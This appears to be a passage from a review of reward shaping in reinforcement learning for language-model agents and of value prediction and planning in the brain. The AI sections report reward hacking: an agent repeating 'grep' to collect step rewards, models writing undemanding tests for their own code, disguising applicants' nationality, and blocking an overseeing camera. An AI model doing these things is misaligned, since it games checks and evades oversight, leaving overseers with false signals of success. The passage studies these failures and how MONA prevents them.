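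Given five attempts per task, a 27-billion-parameter model went from solving three of the 18 tasks at least once to solving five, matching GPT-6 Astra. Its single-attempt success rate was still only 16%, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. On subsets of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, whose tasks take an expert about eight hours, its single-attempt success rate rose from 9% to 14% and from 4% to 10%, respectively. A 320-billion-parameter model improved from 20% to 27% and from 29% to 37%. Hu and colleagues state that the progress reward's advantage over the final reward alone was larger at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. But their benchmark tables include no 27- or 320-billion-parameter model trained with the final reward alone, so it is unclear how much of these gains comes from the progress reward and how much from the new tasks.

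### Checking a proof line by line

In formal mathematics, software can check each step of a proof. Lean is a programming language in which each command of a proof, called a tactic, either follows from what came before or produces an error. Kim and Yun (2026) add this information to GRPO in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The model writes a whole proof, then Lean checks it. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the erroneous tactic and all later ones score −0.1.

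The training program subtracts the group's success rate from each score and adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, each tactic in a successful proof gets 0.75, each valid tactic in a failed proof gets −0.30, and the others get −0.35. If every attempt fails, ordinary GRPO gives no signal, but here the valid tactics get −0.05 and the rest get −0.10, so training discourages errors more than valid tactics.

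Kim and Yun interpret their scores as an approximation to potential-based shaping, with the chance of completing the proof as the potential. The approximation is loose because a valid tactic in a failed proof scores −0.05 whether it nearly completes the proof or contributes nothing, and the scores don't cancel over the attempt. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. However, no tactic in a failed proof gets a positive score, so the model can't gain reward by filling a failed proof with valid but pointless lines.

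They trained two models with 7 billion parameters each. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts.

| Model and test | Before | Final result only | With tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

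The gains are small. MiniF2F has 244 test problems, so the largest advantage over ordinary GRPO is about three problems. But the tactic scores add almost no computation, because Lean has to check the proofs anyway. STP-Lean did worse when trained on the tactic scores without the final result, reaching 56.8% on MiniF2F.

### Collecting rewards without finishing

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on a task where step rewards are easy to earn and the final reward is very hard to earn. The model has 15 turns to fix a software bug. A fix that passes the tests earns 10, and one that fails them earns 0. Submitting without changing anything earns −1, and never submitting earns −2. Each turn can also earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting, running a valid command, and using a suitable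 tool.

If these rewards are simply summed, an agent that issues harmless commands for all 15 turns earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failing fix after five turns earns 2. The trained agent learned to repeat "grep", a text-search command, until its turns ran out. Its total reward rose throughout training while its reward for the task itself fell.

The remedy is to count the step rewards only if the agent eventually submits a real change to the software. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

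| Training | Submitted | Submitted a change | Fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Added rewards, 100 training steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated rewards, 75 training steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated rewards, 100 training steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate stopped the collapse, but the agent fixed one fault in 500 both before and after training. Most of the new submissions contained no change. An empty submission earns −1 instead of −2, so the agent had learned to avoid the worst penalty.

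Gated rewards are not potential-based. They guarantee only that an agent can't earn step rewards without submitting a change. Once it submits one, a longer attempt still earns more than a shorter one. With 15 turns, a failing fix earns at most 6, which is less than the 10 for a working fix. With 100 turns, a failing fix could earn 40, which is more than a quick working fix would earn.

Sun and colleagues found that counting step rewards only after a successful fix slowed the improvement in submissions, compared with counting them after any submission. When step rewards counted without either condition, submissions fell to zero.

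Another approach is to reward changes in progress, so that an agent gets nothing for staying where it is. Hu and colleagues found that using Φ itself as the reward at every step led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of space before submitting. MiRA, which rewards changes, reduced the share of attempts that got stuck midway from about 33% to 21%, but the share that stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to an automatic judge that often accepts the right page without checking the answer.

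### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

All these methods let later rewards influence earlier actions, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps look harmless and whose later steps exploit a fault in the reward. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind remove this influence. They train each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

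In the errand example, an overseer who knows about the payment might assign an approval of 7.29 to starting. The agent then starts, because −2 + 7.29 = 5.29 is more than the 0 it gets for not starting. Suppose the agent could also alter the form so that the employer's software pays 20. An ordinary learner that tries this will learn to repeat it, because TD learning or a multi-step return credits the alteration for the later payment. A MONA agent learns to alter the form only if the overseer approves.

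Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- **Writing software:** a language model wrote tests and then code, and earned a reward when the code passed its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write undemanding tests.
- **Reviewing loan applications:** ordinary training taught a language model to pass on an applicant's nationality in disguised form, because this helped it match biased past decisions.
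- **Moving boxes:** an agent in a grid world was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the episode. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera and collect rewards for more boxes.

MONA avoided the unwanted strategy in each setting. However, it lowers measured reward, since the exploits it avoids score highly, and it gives up any good strategy whose value the overseer can't recognise in advance. It also doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a fault within a single step.

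The overseer's approval serves the same function as an ideal potential, except that MONA is designed to keep later results from correcting it. The agent therefore keeps running the errand after the employer stops paying, until the overseer finds out, and it has no reason to start if the overseer never knew about the payment.

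## Accounts of value prediction and shaping in the brain

An agent trained with MONA relies on an overseer to judge what an action will be worth later. An animal usually has no overseer, so its own brain has to make this judgment. Several accounts use terms from reinforcement learning to explain how it does this. They range from a well-tested claim about dopamine to a speculative model of how people plan.

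### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from them in monkeys that saw or heard a cue shortly before getting a drop of juice. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, pointed out that the firing looked like a TD error:

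- Before the monkey had learned what the cue meant, the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived.
- After learning, they fired at the cue and hardly responded to the juice.
- If the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment it was due.

The TD errors in the errand example follow the same pattern. Once the agent has learned the correct values at γ = 0.9, the step from s1 to s2 has an error of 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0, and a payment that arrives as expected has an error of 10 − 10 = 0. A missing payment gives an error of −10. A positive error now occurs when the chance to run the errand comes up unexpectedly, in a state the agent valued at 0, and its size is 0.9 × 5.29 = 4.76.

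*Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) showed that when the juice came later than usual, firing dropped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. These recordings show only that dopamine varies with the error. To test whether animals learn from this signal, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) activated dopamine neurons in rats as they received a reward they already expected. The rats then learned about an extra cue that they would otherwise have ignored.

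One-step TD learning implies that the error should move back gradually from the reward to the cue, as the payment's effect moved back through the errand one state per episode. For a long time researchers had trouble finding this shift. Its absence would not rule out TD learning, since an agent with eligibility traces can pass credit to the cue directly, but it left room for other theories. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that dopamine helps an animal look back from a reward to its likely causes, and reported results in mice that fit this proposal better than they fit the usual TD models. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) responded with an experiment in which mice also received rewards without the cue. The rival theory did not explain the mice's dopamine signals, but TD learning did, provided that the model represented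 the time between trials properly.

Two other findings from 2025 concern differences between neurons. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. The errand is worth starting at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.5, so signals from neurons with these two discount factors could favour opposite choices. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflects how unexpected an action is, regardless of its value. Such a signal could build habits through repetition alone.

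The TD account therefore still describes many dopamine neurons well, but not all of them, and a single discount factor is too simple. An animal that learned by TD alone would also need many meals to connect a food with its effects hours later.

### Liking as an early estimate of a food's worth

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "liking" from "wanting". "Liking" is the immediate pleasure of a reward, such as food. Researchers gauge it in animals from face and mouth movements, such as licking the lips. "Wanting" is how strongly the reward motivates behaviour. Drugs that alter dopamine affect "wanting" but not the facial signs of "liking", and people with an addiction may "want" a drug intensely even when it no longer gives them much pleasure.

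Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, asks why an animal should have both. Survival depends on nutrition, but the gut takes a long time to assess it, and by then the animal has done many other things. Taste gives an immediate estimate, which Dayan treats as a potential. The animal receives credit for the expected nutrition when it tastes the food, and that credit is subtracted when the gut's own assessment arrives.

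In his simulation, each trial begins in a state s0. With probability 0.3 the animal gets a piece of food, and otherwise the trial ends. The food leads through a chain of states to a digestive reward of 1 at the tenth step. There is no discounting, so the value of s0 is 0.3. The learning rate is 0.1 and all value estimates start at 0.

Without shaping, learning is very slow because value moves back along the chain one state at a time and only on the 30% of trials that include food, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between an estimate and its target. By Dayan's equations, the average estimate for s0 takes roughly 300 trials to reach half its correct value.

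With shaping, the potential is 1 from the first taste until the digestive reward arrives, and 0 otherwise. The first piece of food produces a TD error of

0 + (1 − 0) + 0 − 0 = 1

in which the bracket is the change in potential. The estimate for s0 rises immediately to 0.1, and on average it reaches half its correct value after seven trials. When the digestive reward of 1 arrives, the potential falls from 1 to 0 and the two cancel. The states in between never produce an error, so the animal has nothing to learn about them.

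A less accurate potential can cause a temporary dip in the value estimate. When Dayan let the potential fade steadily during digestion and spread the reward over five steps, the estimate for s0 rose quickly, dipped for a couple of hundred trials as the effect of the fading potential reached it, and then recovered. The same problem occurred in the errand example when the potential was high only at s1, and there the greedy agent gave up during the dip.

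Dayan also simulated three foods whose taste and nutrition don't always match, with a learning rate of 0.4. One is very sweet and useless (potential 2, reward 0). Another is nutritious without being sweet (potential 0, reward 2), and the third is moderately sweet and nutritious (both 1). If digestion again takes ten steps, his equations give these values for the state in which the animal is about to taste each food:

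| Exposures | Sweet, useless | Not sweet, nutritious | Moderate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.35 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 1.00 |

The sweet food looks best for the first 20 exposures but ends up worthless. Each time the animal eats it, the potential drops from 2 to 0 with no nutrition to make up for the drop, and this error of −2 slowly propagates back to earlier predictions. As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment, so the figures are predictions.

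Related experiments separate taste from digestion. An animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another to its stomach, and what reaches the gut determines how much the animal consumes in the long run. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, triggers as much dopamine in the ventral (lower) striatum as sugar does, as we would expect if the brain gave early credit for sweetness. Fructose fits this account less well, because it apparently produces no strong "wanting" after digestion, even though it can taste sweeter than glucose and the liver can turn it into fat.

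The weakest part of this account is that the brain must later subtract the credit it gives for sweetness. If it never did, "liking" would be a plain bonus, and the useless food would stay attractive permanently. To subtract the credit correctly, the brain has to maintain the potential throughout digestion and remember which food it belongs to. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and useless pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals were poor at telling which pellet had nourished them. Dayan leaves open whether the systems behind pleasure can stay active long enough.

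Experience can also change the potential. An animal that falls ill after a meal may come to dislike the taste, even if the food did not cause the illness. Occasional changes like this don't alter the final learned values. But an animal that now avoids the food may never find out that it was harmless, just as a potential of −4 at s1 stopped the greedy agent from trying the errand again.

### Emotions as shaping rewards

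Taste can supply a potential only for things an animal puts in its mouth. Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, suggest that some emotions do the same job for goals in general. Their example is a dieter who takes a slice of pie at a buffet, enjoys it and then feels guilty. The dieter's model of the world says that eating pie leads away from the goal. On their proposal, guilt is a negative shaping reward that the dieter computes from this model, and it gradually retrains the habit of taking pie. (They call it a pseudoreward, but it comes from a potential and does not train a separate subtask.)

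A simulation tested the idea in a maze whose goal was 24 steps from the start. The program approximated values with repeated Bellman updates and used them as the shaping potential for a simple Q-learner. With 24 updates, the values reached back to the start, and the learner found the shortest path in its first episode. It also learned the path in less computing time than a Dyna agent. The simulation shows that such a system would work, but it can't show that guilt works this way because it involved no people.

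In the first study in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026), 101 participants chose repeatedly between two images, saw what each would have paid (from a loss of $5 to a gain of $5), and sometimes rated how they felt. Their feelings depended on the money and on how it compared with both what they expected and what the other option would have paid. Across three tasks, participants also preferred options that had made them feel better, even after accounting for the money those options paid.

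So feelings seem to act as rewards of their own, but it is unclear whether they act as a potential. If good feelings only stood in for money that would come later, the preference for them should fade once people had learned what each option paid. If they are a separate reward, the participants were pursuing something besides money, and the shaping theorem does not apply. The ratings may also have reflected how much each person cared about a given sum, which a dollar amount does not measure.

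### Byrnes's loop of thoughts and scores

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain, has a broader proposal. He applies value prediction to thoughts as well as to situations. In his model, planning is a loop:

1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a memory, a plan or a decision to stand up.
2. Learned predictors, perhaps hundreds of them, score the thought. One predicts its valence, the brain's running judgment of whether the current thought or plan is good or bad. The others predict bodily reactions such as salivation or goosebumps.
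3. Hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these scores, along with direct information about hunger, pain and so on. They either accept the predicted valence or override it with their own.
4. If the resulting valence is positive, the thought persists and can guide movement or call up further thoughts. If it is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The predictors adjust so that next time they come closer to what the hardwired circuits decided.

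In the terms used so far, the cortex is roughly the policy and the world model together, and the predictor of valence is the critic. Options mostly come to mind one after another. For example, a person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps the second idea only if it scores better than the first.

Byrnes says these are his own beliefs, not a consensus among neuroscientists. His running example is prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Before his first bite, the predictors in his brain forecast something mildly pleasant. The taste set off a much stronger reaction in the brainstem, and the predictors adjusted. From then on, any thought that included eating this cake had positive valence.

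### From idle wish to action

Byrnes explains how liking cake leads someone to go and get it. Thoughts about the cake can become more and more real, from musing about it, to considering a way to get it, to deciding to do so, to lifting the fork. He thinks each step raises valence. The predictors learn early in life that the most real thoughts often come just before the thing itself, and that less real thoughts often come just before more real ones. This is TD learning applied to thoughts, and it produces the same upward slope as the errand's values of 8.1, 9 and 10. Once the cake itself seems good, so do the thoughts that lead to it. Since the cortex tends to keep whichever thought has the higher valence, a person drifts from wishing to planning to acting.

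Byrnes calls this process reward shaping, though he admits that he has no rigorous model of it. Valence behaves like a potential in one respect: stepping back from a decision to a daydream lowers it by as much as stepping forward raised it, so a cycle of thoughts brings no net gain. But an agent can eventually correct for a bad potential, whereas an error in valence changes behaviour at once, because valence determines which thought is kept on the ladder. The ladder is therefore closer to a planner that picks whatever has the highest estimated value, and the shaping theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it.

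The difference matters if a person benefits from the level of valence at each moment and not only from its increases. The person could then gain more from enjoying the plan for as long as possible than from carrying it out, just as the agent waited in s3 forever when value was used as a reward.

Eli Tyre raised a version of this problem. Byrnes had originally suggested that a thought counts as more real when it activates the idea of eating the cake more strongly. Tyre objected that a vivid fantasy of eating cake surely activates that idea more than looking up a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk, even though looking up the cash machine is far more likely to lead to eating cake.

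In January 2026 Byrnes softened the claim about activation, and he no longer takes a position on exactly what makes a thought more real. He still thinks the strength of activation is probably part of it, but he expects other signals to matter too. He argues that since people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, some signals in the cortex must distinguish the two, and the predictors can learn to use them. Fantasies keep a little positive valence because they sometimes lead to plans, and because imagining something can be rewarding in itself. He also cites a 2025 paper by Nadine Dijkstra, Stephen Fleming and colleagues on how the brain separates imagination from reality. Their experiment concerned whether people had seen or only imagined a faint pattern, which is quite different from telling a workable plan from a fantasy.

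The revision answers Tyre's objection but makes the account harder to test. A strong pull towards fantasy would have been evidence against the original version. Under the new version, it could instead mean that the predictors have not yet learned the difference, and the account will remain this hard to test until someone identifies the signals.

Another reader asked why thought stays on one topic. If the cortex favours whichever thought scores higher, a person halfway through planning a cake could start thinking about a warm blanket, then a nap, and never finish anything. Byrnes replied that a concrete plan usually scores higher than an idle wish for something else. Suppose the cake and the blanket are equally attractive, each with a valence of 8.1 as a wish and 9 as a plan. Someone with a plan for the cake would drop from 9 to 8.1 by turning to the blanket, so they keep thinking about the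 cake.

This explains why people persist with a plan once they have begun it. It doesn't explain what happens when two plans are equally far along, or when the next step in a plan is so unpleasant that a daydream scores higher. People do get distracted at such moments, so the model doesn't need to rule out distraction. But it doesn't specify how often the cortex produces a competing topic, so it can't predict how often people get distracted.

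### Ordering a cake while nauseous

Byrnes's hardest case is ordering a cake for next week while feeling sick. Picking up the phone is a step towards eating, so one of the bodily predictors responds weakly to the thought of doing it. The hardwired circuits combine that signal with the current nausea and lower the thought's valence. Ordering therefore feels unpleasant to think about, even though the person knows the nausea will have passed by the time the cake arrives.

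He describes two ways the person may still place the order. The predicted valence of having the cake may be high enough to outweigh the nausea, just as the errand's later payment outweighs its cost of 2. Or the person may think of something else that has its own positive valence, such as being someone who plans sensibly.

The second route resembles the extra reward that makes the errand's first step attractive. This explanation is hard to test because it fits both outcomes. If the person orders, the helpful thought was strong enough, and if not, it was too weak. The model's claims about which predictions reach far into the future are easier to test. Byrnes argues that bodily predictions mostly fade within seconds, and that most longer-range prediction comes from valence. Two experiments with rats are relevant to this claim.

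### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that a cue's value can change before the animal has any new experience of what the cue predicts. The procedure went as follows:

1. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. Eight seconds later it withdrew, and the rat got a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A second lever came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third came before nothing.
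2. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to shrink from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.
3. On a later day, the researchers injected drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in.
4. They presented the levers again, this time without any squirts.

The rats went straight to the salt lever, sniffed and gnawed at it. They engaged with it more than ten times as much as before, and nearly as much as with the sugar lever. Their behaviour towards the other two levers stayed the same. The change appeared on the first presentations, when strong salt had always tasted disgusting to the rats.

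A TD learner can't do this, because its value for the lever is learned from past experience, all of it bad, and would stay negative until the rat had tasted salt in its new state. For the same reason, the agent keeps running the errand after the employer stops paying.

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats used a model. The lever predicts salt specifically, not just something bad, so the rat can re-evaluate the prediction in its present condition. The response is "Pavlovian" because the cue triggers it directly, whether or not it achieves anything, and gnawing the lever had never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge also point out that the usual account of model-based planning is incomplete. A search through remembered outcomes would end at an unpleasant memory of salt, so something else has to supply the new, positive value.

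In Byrnes's model, one of the learned predictors signals that salt is coming, just as it did during training. Hardwired circuits respond to that signal with negative valence in a well-fed rat, but in a salt-starved one they respond with positive valence and override the learned prediction that the lever is bad. This requires no search. The two accounts agree on the main point, that the rat predicts salt separately from how good salt is, but they differ on whether the rat then has to consult a model of the future.

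Formal models can reproduce the switch. In *Reward Bases* (2024), the learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by the state of the body. If the lever has a salt value of 1 and the weight for salt goes from −1 to +1, the lever's total value flips immediately, with no new learning. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), bodily state also transforms a cue's learned value when the animal encounters the cue.

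Dopamine's part in this is unclear. In the salt experiment, a marker of neural activity rose in the ventral tegmental area when a salt-hungry rat saw the lever, but salt hunger alone did not raise it. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that the dopamine released by a food cue fell quickly once rats had been fed until they were full, without further pairing of cue and food. Dopamine signals can therefore reflect the body's current needs as well as past rewards. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the "wanting" system, left the appetite for salt unchanged, so dopamine activity may accompany the change in value without causing it.

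### Incentive learning

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Bernard Balleine (1992) trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed some of them until they were full. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, recounts that when the lever no longer delivered anything, full rats and hungry rats pressed it equally often. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few tries. They had to eat while full to learn that food was worth little to them in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

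Anthony Dickinson and Balleine found the same with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later tested thirsty, with neither device giving a reward, they favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

The salt-starved rats needed no such experience. Dayan and Berridge attribute this difference to the type of learning. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, while pressing a lever for food is an action that the rat chooses for its outcome, and they suggest that the system behind such choices relies on remembered pleasure. Byrnes attributes the difference to how far ahead the reward is. The salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, but a rat that presses for food still has to walk to a tray, open a flap and start eating. By his account, the bodily predictions have faded to almost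 nothing that far ahead, leaving a general valence that the rat learned while hungry.

The rats in Balleine's study had to open the flap themselves, and flap-opening, unlike lever-pressing, responded to hunger without any new experience. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap. A 1995 follow-up found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the food and more for actions further from it.

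The gradient favours Byrnes's explanation but isn't conclusive, because going to the flap may itself be a Pavlovian response to the place where food appears. Dayan and Berridge would then expect it to change at once. A clearer test would put a long gap between a Pavlovian cue and the salt. If distance is what matters, the instant change should weaken. *Reward Bases* also has difficulty explaining an effect of distance, since reweighting by bodily state should work at any distance unless something else limits it.

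Dickinson had an experience that fits the pattern. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. He had planned using the old value of watermelon, and the new aversion took effect only when he was near the fruit.

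### When a predictor of reward becomes a goal

In all these accounts, something that predicts a reward takes on some of the reward's value. An animal may even pursue the predictor for its own sake. Rats will press a lever just to turn on a light that used to come before food, an effect called conditioned reinforcement. This effect alone doesn't show that rats value the light for its own sake, because they may expect food to follow it.

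Rigoli's review relies on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues (2005) that ruled out this explanation. Rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to get the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. In his terms, the rats had learned a value for the cue through TD-like learning, and this value then entered the reward function, the part of their decision-making that determines which outcomes are worth having.

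Robert Rescorla (1980) taught rats that a light predicted food, and then that a tone predicted the light. When the food lost its value, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. The value of the tone, which was further from the food, depended less on the food than the value of the light did. Similarly, rats avoid pressing a lever that brings on a cue they associate with shock.

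A simpler explanation is that the cue's stored value was out of date. The rats in Parkinson's experiment had learned that the sugar water was bad, but they had not yet learned the cue's new value. If so, the cue is like Dayan's sweet but useless food, which is attractive at first and loses its appeal as the expected benefit fails to arrive.

The two readings imply different results when an animal repeatedly meets the cue with nothing after it. The cue's value should fade if it is an out-of-date prediction, but last if the cue has become a true goal. Conditioned reinforcers do lose their power under these conditions, which supports the simpler reading. Rigoli replies that the value may survive in a hidden form. In ordinary conditioning, a faded response can return when the animal meets the cue in a different place, but researchers have not established whether conditioned reinforcers recover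 this way. He also notes that rats' chosen actions become less sensitive to the value of the outcome after long training, and that nobody has checked whether the same is true of conditioned reinforcement.

Rigoli suggests that people may have first valued money, good grades and even ideals such as respect for tradition as predictors of other rewards. He observes that people mostly acquire their ethical values when young and keep them, as we would expect if those values had become lasting goals. But a person who respects tradition usually still receives approval for it, so the value may persist because it still predicts a reward.

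## How people plan through losses and set subgoals

An agent with a suitable discount factor still refuses the errand if it doesn't plan far enough ahead to include the payment. People make the same kind of mistake in laboratory tasks where researchers know the best plan, especially when that plan includes a large loss.

### Stopping at a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Two keys led from each box to two other boxes, and each of the 12 possible moves won or lost a fixed sum. Three moves brought a large loss of 140, 100 or 70 pence, depending on the volunteer's group. The others lost 20 pence, won 20 or won 140.

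The volunteers first learned how the boxes were connected, and had to reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts before going on. In each round of the main task, they started in a random box and made two to eight moves, aiming for the highest total. Half the time, they had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing the result of each, so they had to plan.

With eight moves there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. A person can avoid evaluating many of them by dropping any sequence as soon as it meets a large loss, which is called aversive pruning. But a large loss sometimes came just before the gain of 140, and the two moves together were worth 0 in the first group, +40 in the second and +70 in the third. In the first group, there was always an equally good sequence without a large loss, so pruning cost nothing. In the other two groups it could cost money, but people still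 pruned. They gave up the most income in the third group, where the large loss was smallest.

People in the 70-pence group accepted an immediate large loss in a three-move round when a larger gain followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move round, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

### Separating pruning from its rivals

A person might avoid these sequences for other reasons, such as rarely looking far ahead or disliking losses more than they like gains. Huys and colleagues compared models in which a person may stop planning after any move:

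Q(s, a) = r + (1 − p) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here p is the probability of stopping, and a person who stops counts everything later as zero. They added one feature at a time:

1. With full lookahead, p is always 0. This model predicted 77% of choices, where guessing would get 50%.
2. With a short horizon, p is the same after every move. This has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − p.
3. With pruning, p has one value after a large loss and another after any other move.
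4. The last model adds an attraction to boxes that have usually led to gains. It predicted 91% of choices.

Each addition improved the fit even after a penalty for the extra parameters, so pruning accounts for only part of the rise from 77% to 91%.

The attraction in the last model accounts for a separate mistake. One move lost 20 pence but led to a box from which the next move could win 140. People made this move about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left, and still made it about 40% of the time when they had only one, although the other key would have won them 20 pence. Like the Atari agent on the ladder, they moved to a state that was valuable only because of what could follow it.

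For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. A short planning horizon alone can't explain this difference, because it should affect planning equally after every kind of move.

Loss aversion is harder to rule out. Suppose a loss of 100 comes before a gain of 140. Someone who prunes at the loss values the sequence at −100, but someone who considers both moves would reach the same value if they treated the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues therefore fitted models that let each person weigh the four sums differently. People gave the largest loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain. Pruning still improved the fit, while adding loss aversion to the best model didn't improve it further.

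The estimated probability of stopping did not differ reliably between the groups, although pruning cost them different amounts. Huys and colleagues conclude that pruning is a reflex that a large loss sets off, whether or not it helps. A fixed probability can still produce different behaviour in each group, as this calculation for a loss followed by a gain of 140 shows:

| Large loss | True value of the two moves | Value with a 60% chance of stopping | Chance of stopping at which the value is zero |
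|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | +70 | −14 | 50% |
| 100 | +40 | −44 | 29% |
| 140 | 0 | −84 | 0% |

An agent can prune more often on the errand and still find it worth starting, because the payment is much larger than the loss. With γ = 0.9, the discounted payment is 7.29. If the agent prunes with probability p after the loss of 2, it values starting the errand at −2 + (1 − p) × 7.29, which is positive for any p below about 73%.

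### Pruning and depression

In 2008, Peter Dayan and Quentin Huys proposed that the brain chemical serotonin supports this kind of pruning. On their theory, people at risk of depression rely heavily on pruning, and it weakens during a depressive episode, which exposes them to more unpleasant thoughts. The 2012 experiment seemed to fit the first part of the theory. Among its healthy volunteers, those with more depressive symptoms, though still mild ones, pruned more after large losses.

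In *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) tested the second part with 30 unmedicated depressed people and 31 healthy people. In both groups, the estimated chance of pruning after a large loss was about 60%. The results were about 3.7 times as likely if the groups pruned equally as if they differed. Among the depressed participants, pruning was unrelated to symptom severity. Faulkner and colleagues add that their group's work after the original study had already failed to reproduce its link between pruning and mood.

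Most of the depressed participants had mild or moderate symptoms, and the study was too small to detect a slight difference. It also used only the loss of 140, so it replicates the tendency to prune but doesn't test whether people keep pruning when it costs them money.

The two studies had different results on loss aversion. In the later one, the large gain had about three times the weight of the large loss, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that this task makes it hard to separate pruning from a preference for risk. The evidence for pruning is more consistent, since it was needed to explain people's choices in both studies.

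### Pruning as a saving of effort

A planner with limited time should also ignore some branches, and those that begin with a large loss are good candidates. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, propose a planner that works like this:

1. It scores each partly explored sequence by adding the rewards it has already foreseen to a stored estimate of what follows.
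2. For each sequence, it calculates how much looking one step further could be expected to improve its final choice.
3. It extends the sequence with the largest expected improvement if this is worth more than the time it takes. Otherwise it stops planning and acts.

Suppose one sequence scores g less than the best one, and looking a step further would change its score by a random amount with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ. The expected improvement is

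σ[φ(g/σ) − (g/σ)Φ(−g/σ)]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a value below a given number. If the best sequence scores 0 and σ is 70, looking past a loss of 70 is worth 5.8 pence. Looking past a loss of 100 is worth 2.4, and past a loss of 140 only 0.6. If a further step of thought costs 3 pence in time, the planner should look past the smallest loss and prune at the other two.

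In simulations of the six-box task, this planner shared several of people's weaknesses. It chose the best sequence less often when that sequence was long or contained a large loss, and the effect was stronger for larger losses. But it did much better than people in two-move rounds, where people often missed the best sequence if it included a large loss, even though they had only four sequences to check. Sezener and colleagues suggest that people may not use their full planning capacity.

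Sezener and colleagues treat it as established that people prune more when losses are larger. Huys and colleagues found that people avoided larger losses more often, but they attributed this to the losses themselves rather than to more pruning, because the estimated probability of stopping was about the same in each group. With only 15 or 16 people per group, they could have missed a moderate difference in that probability.

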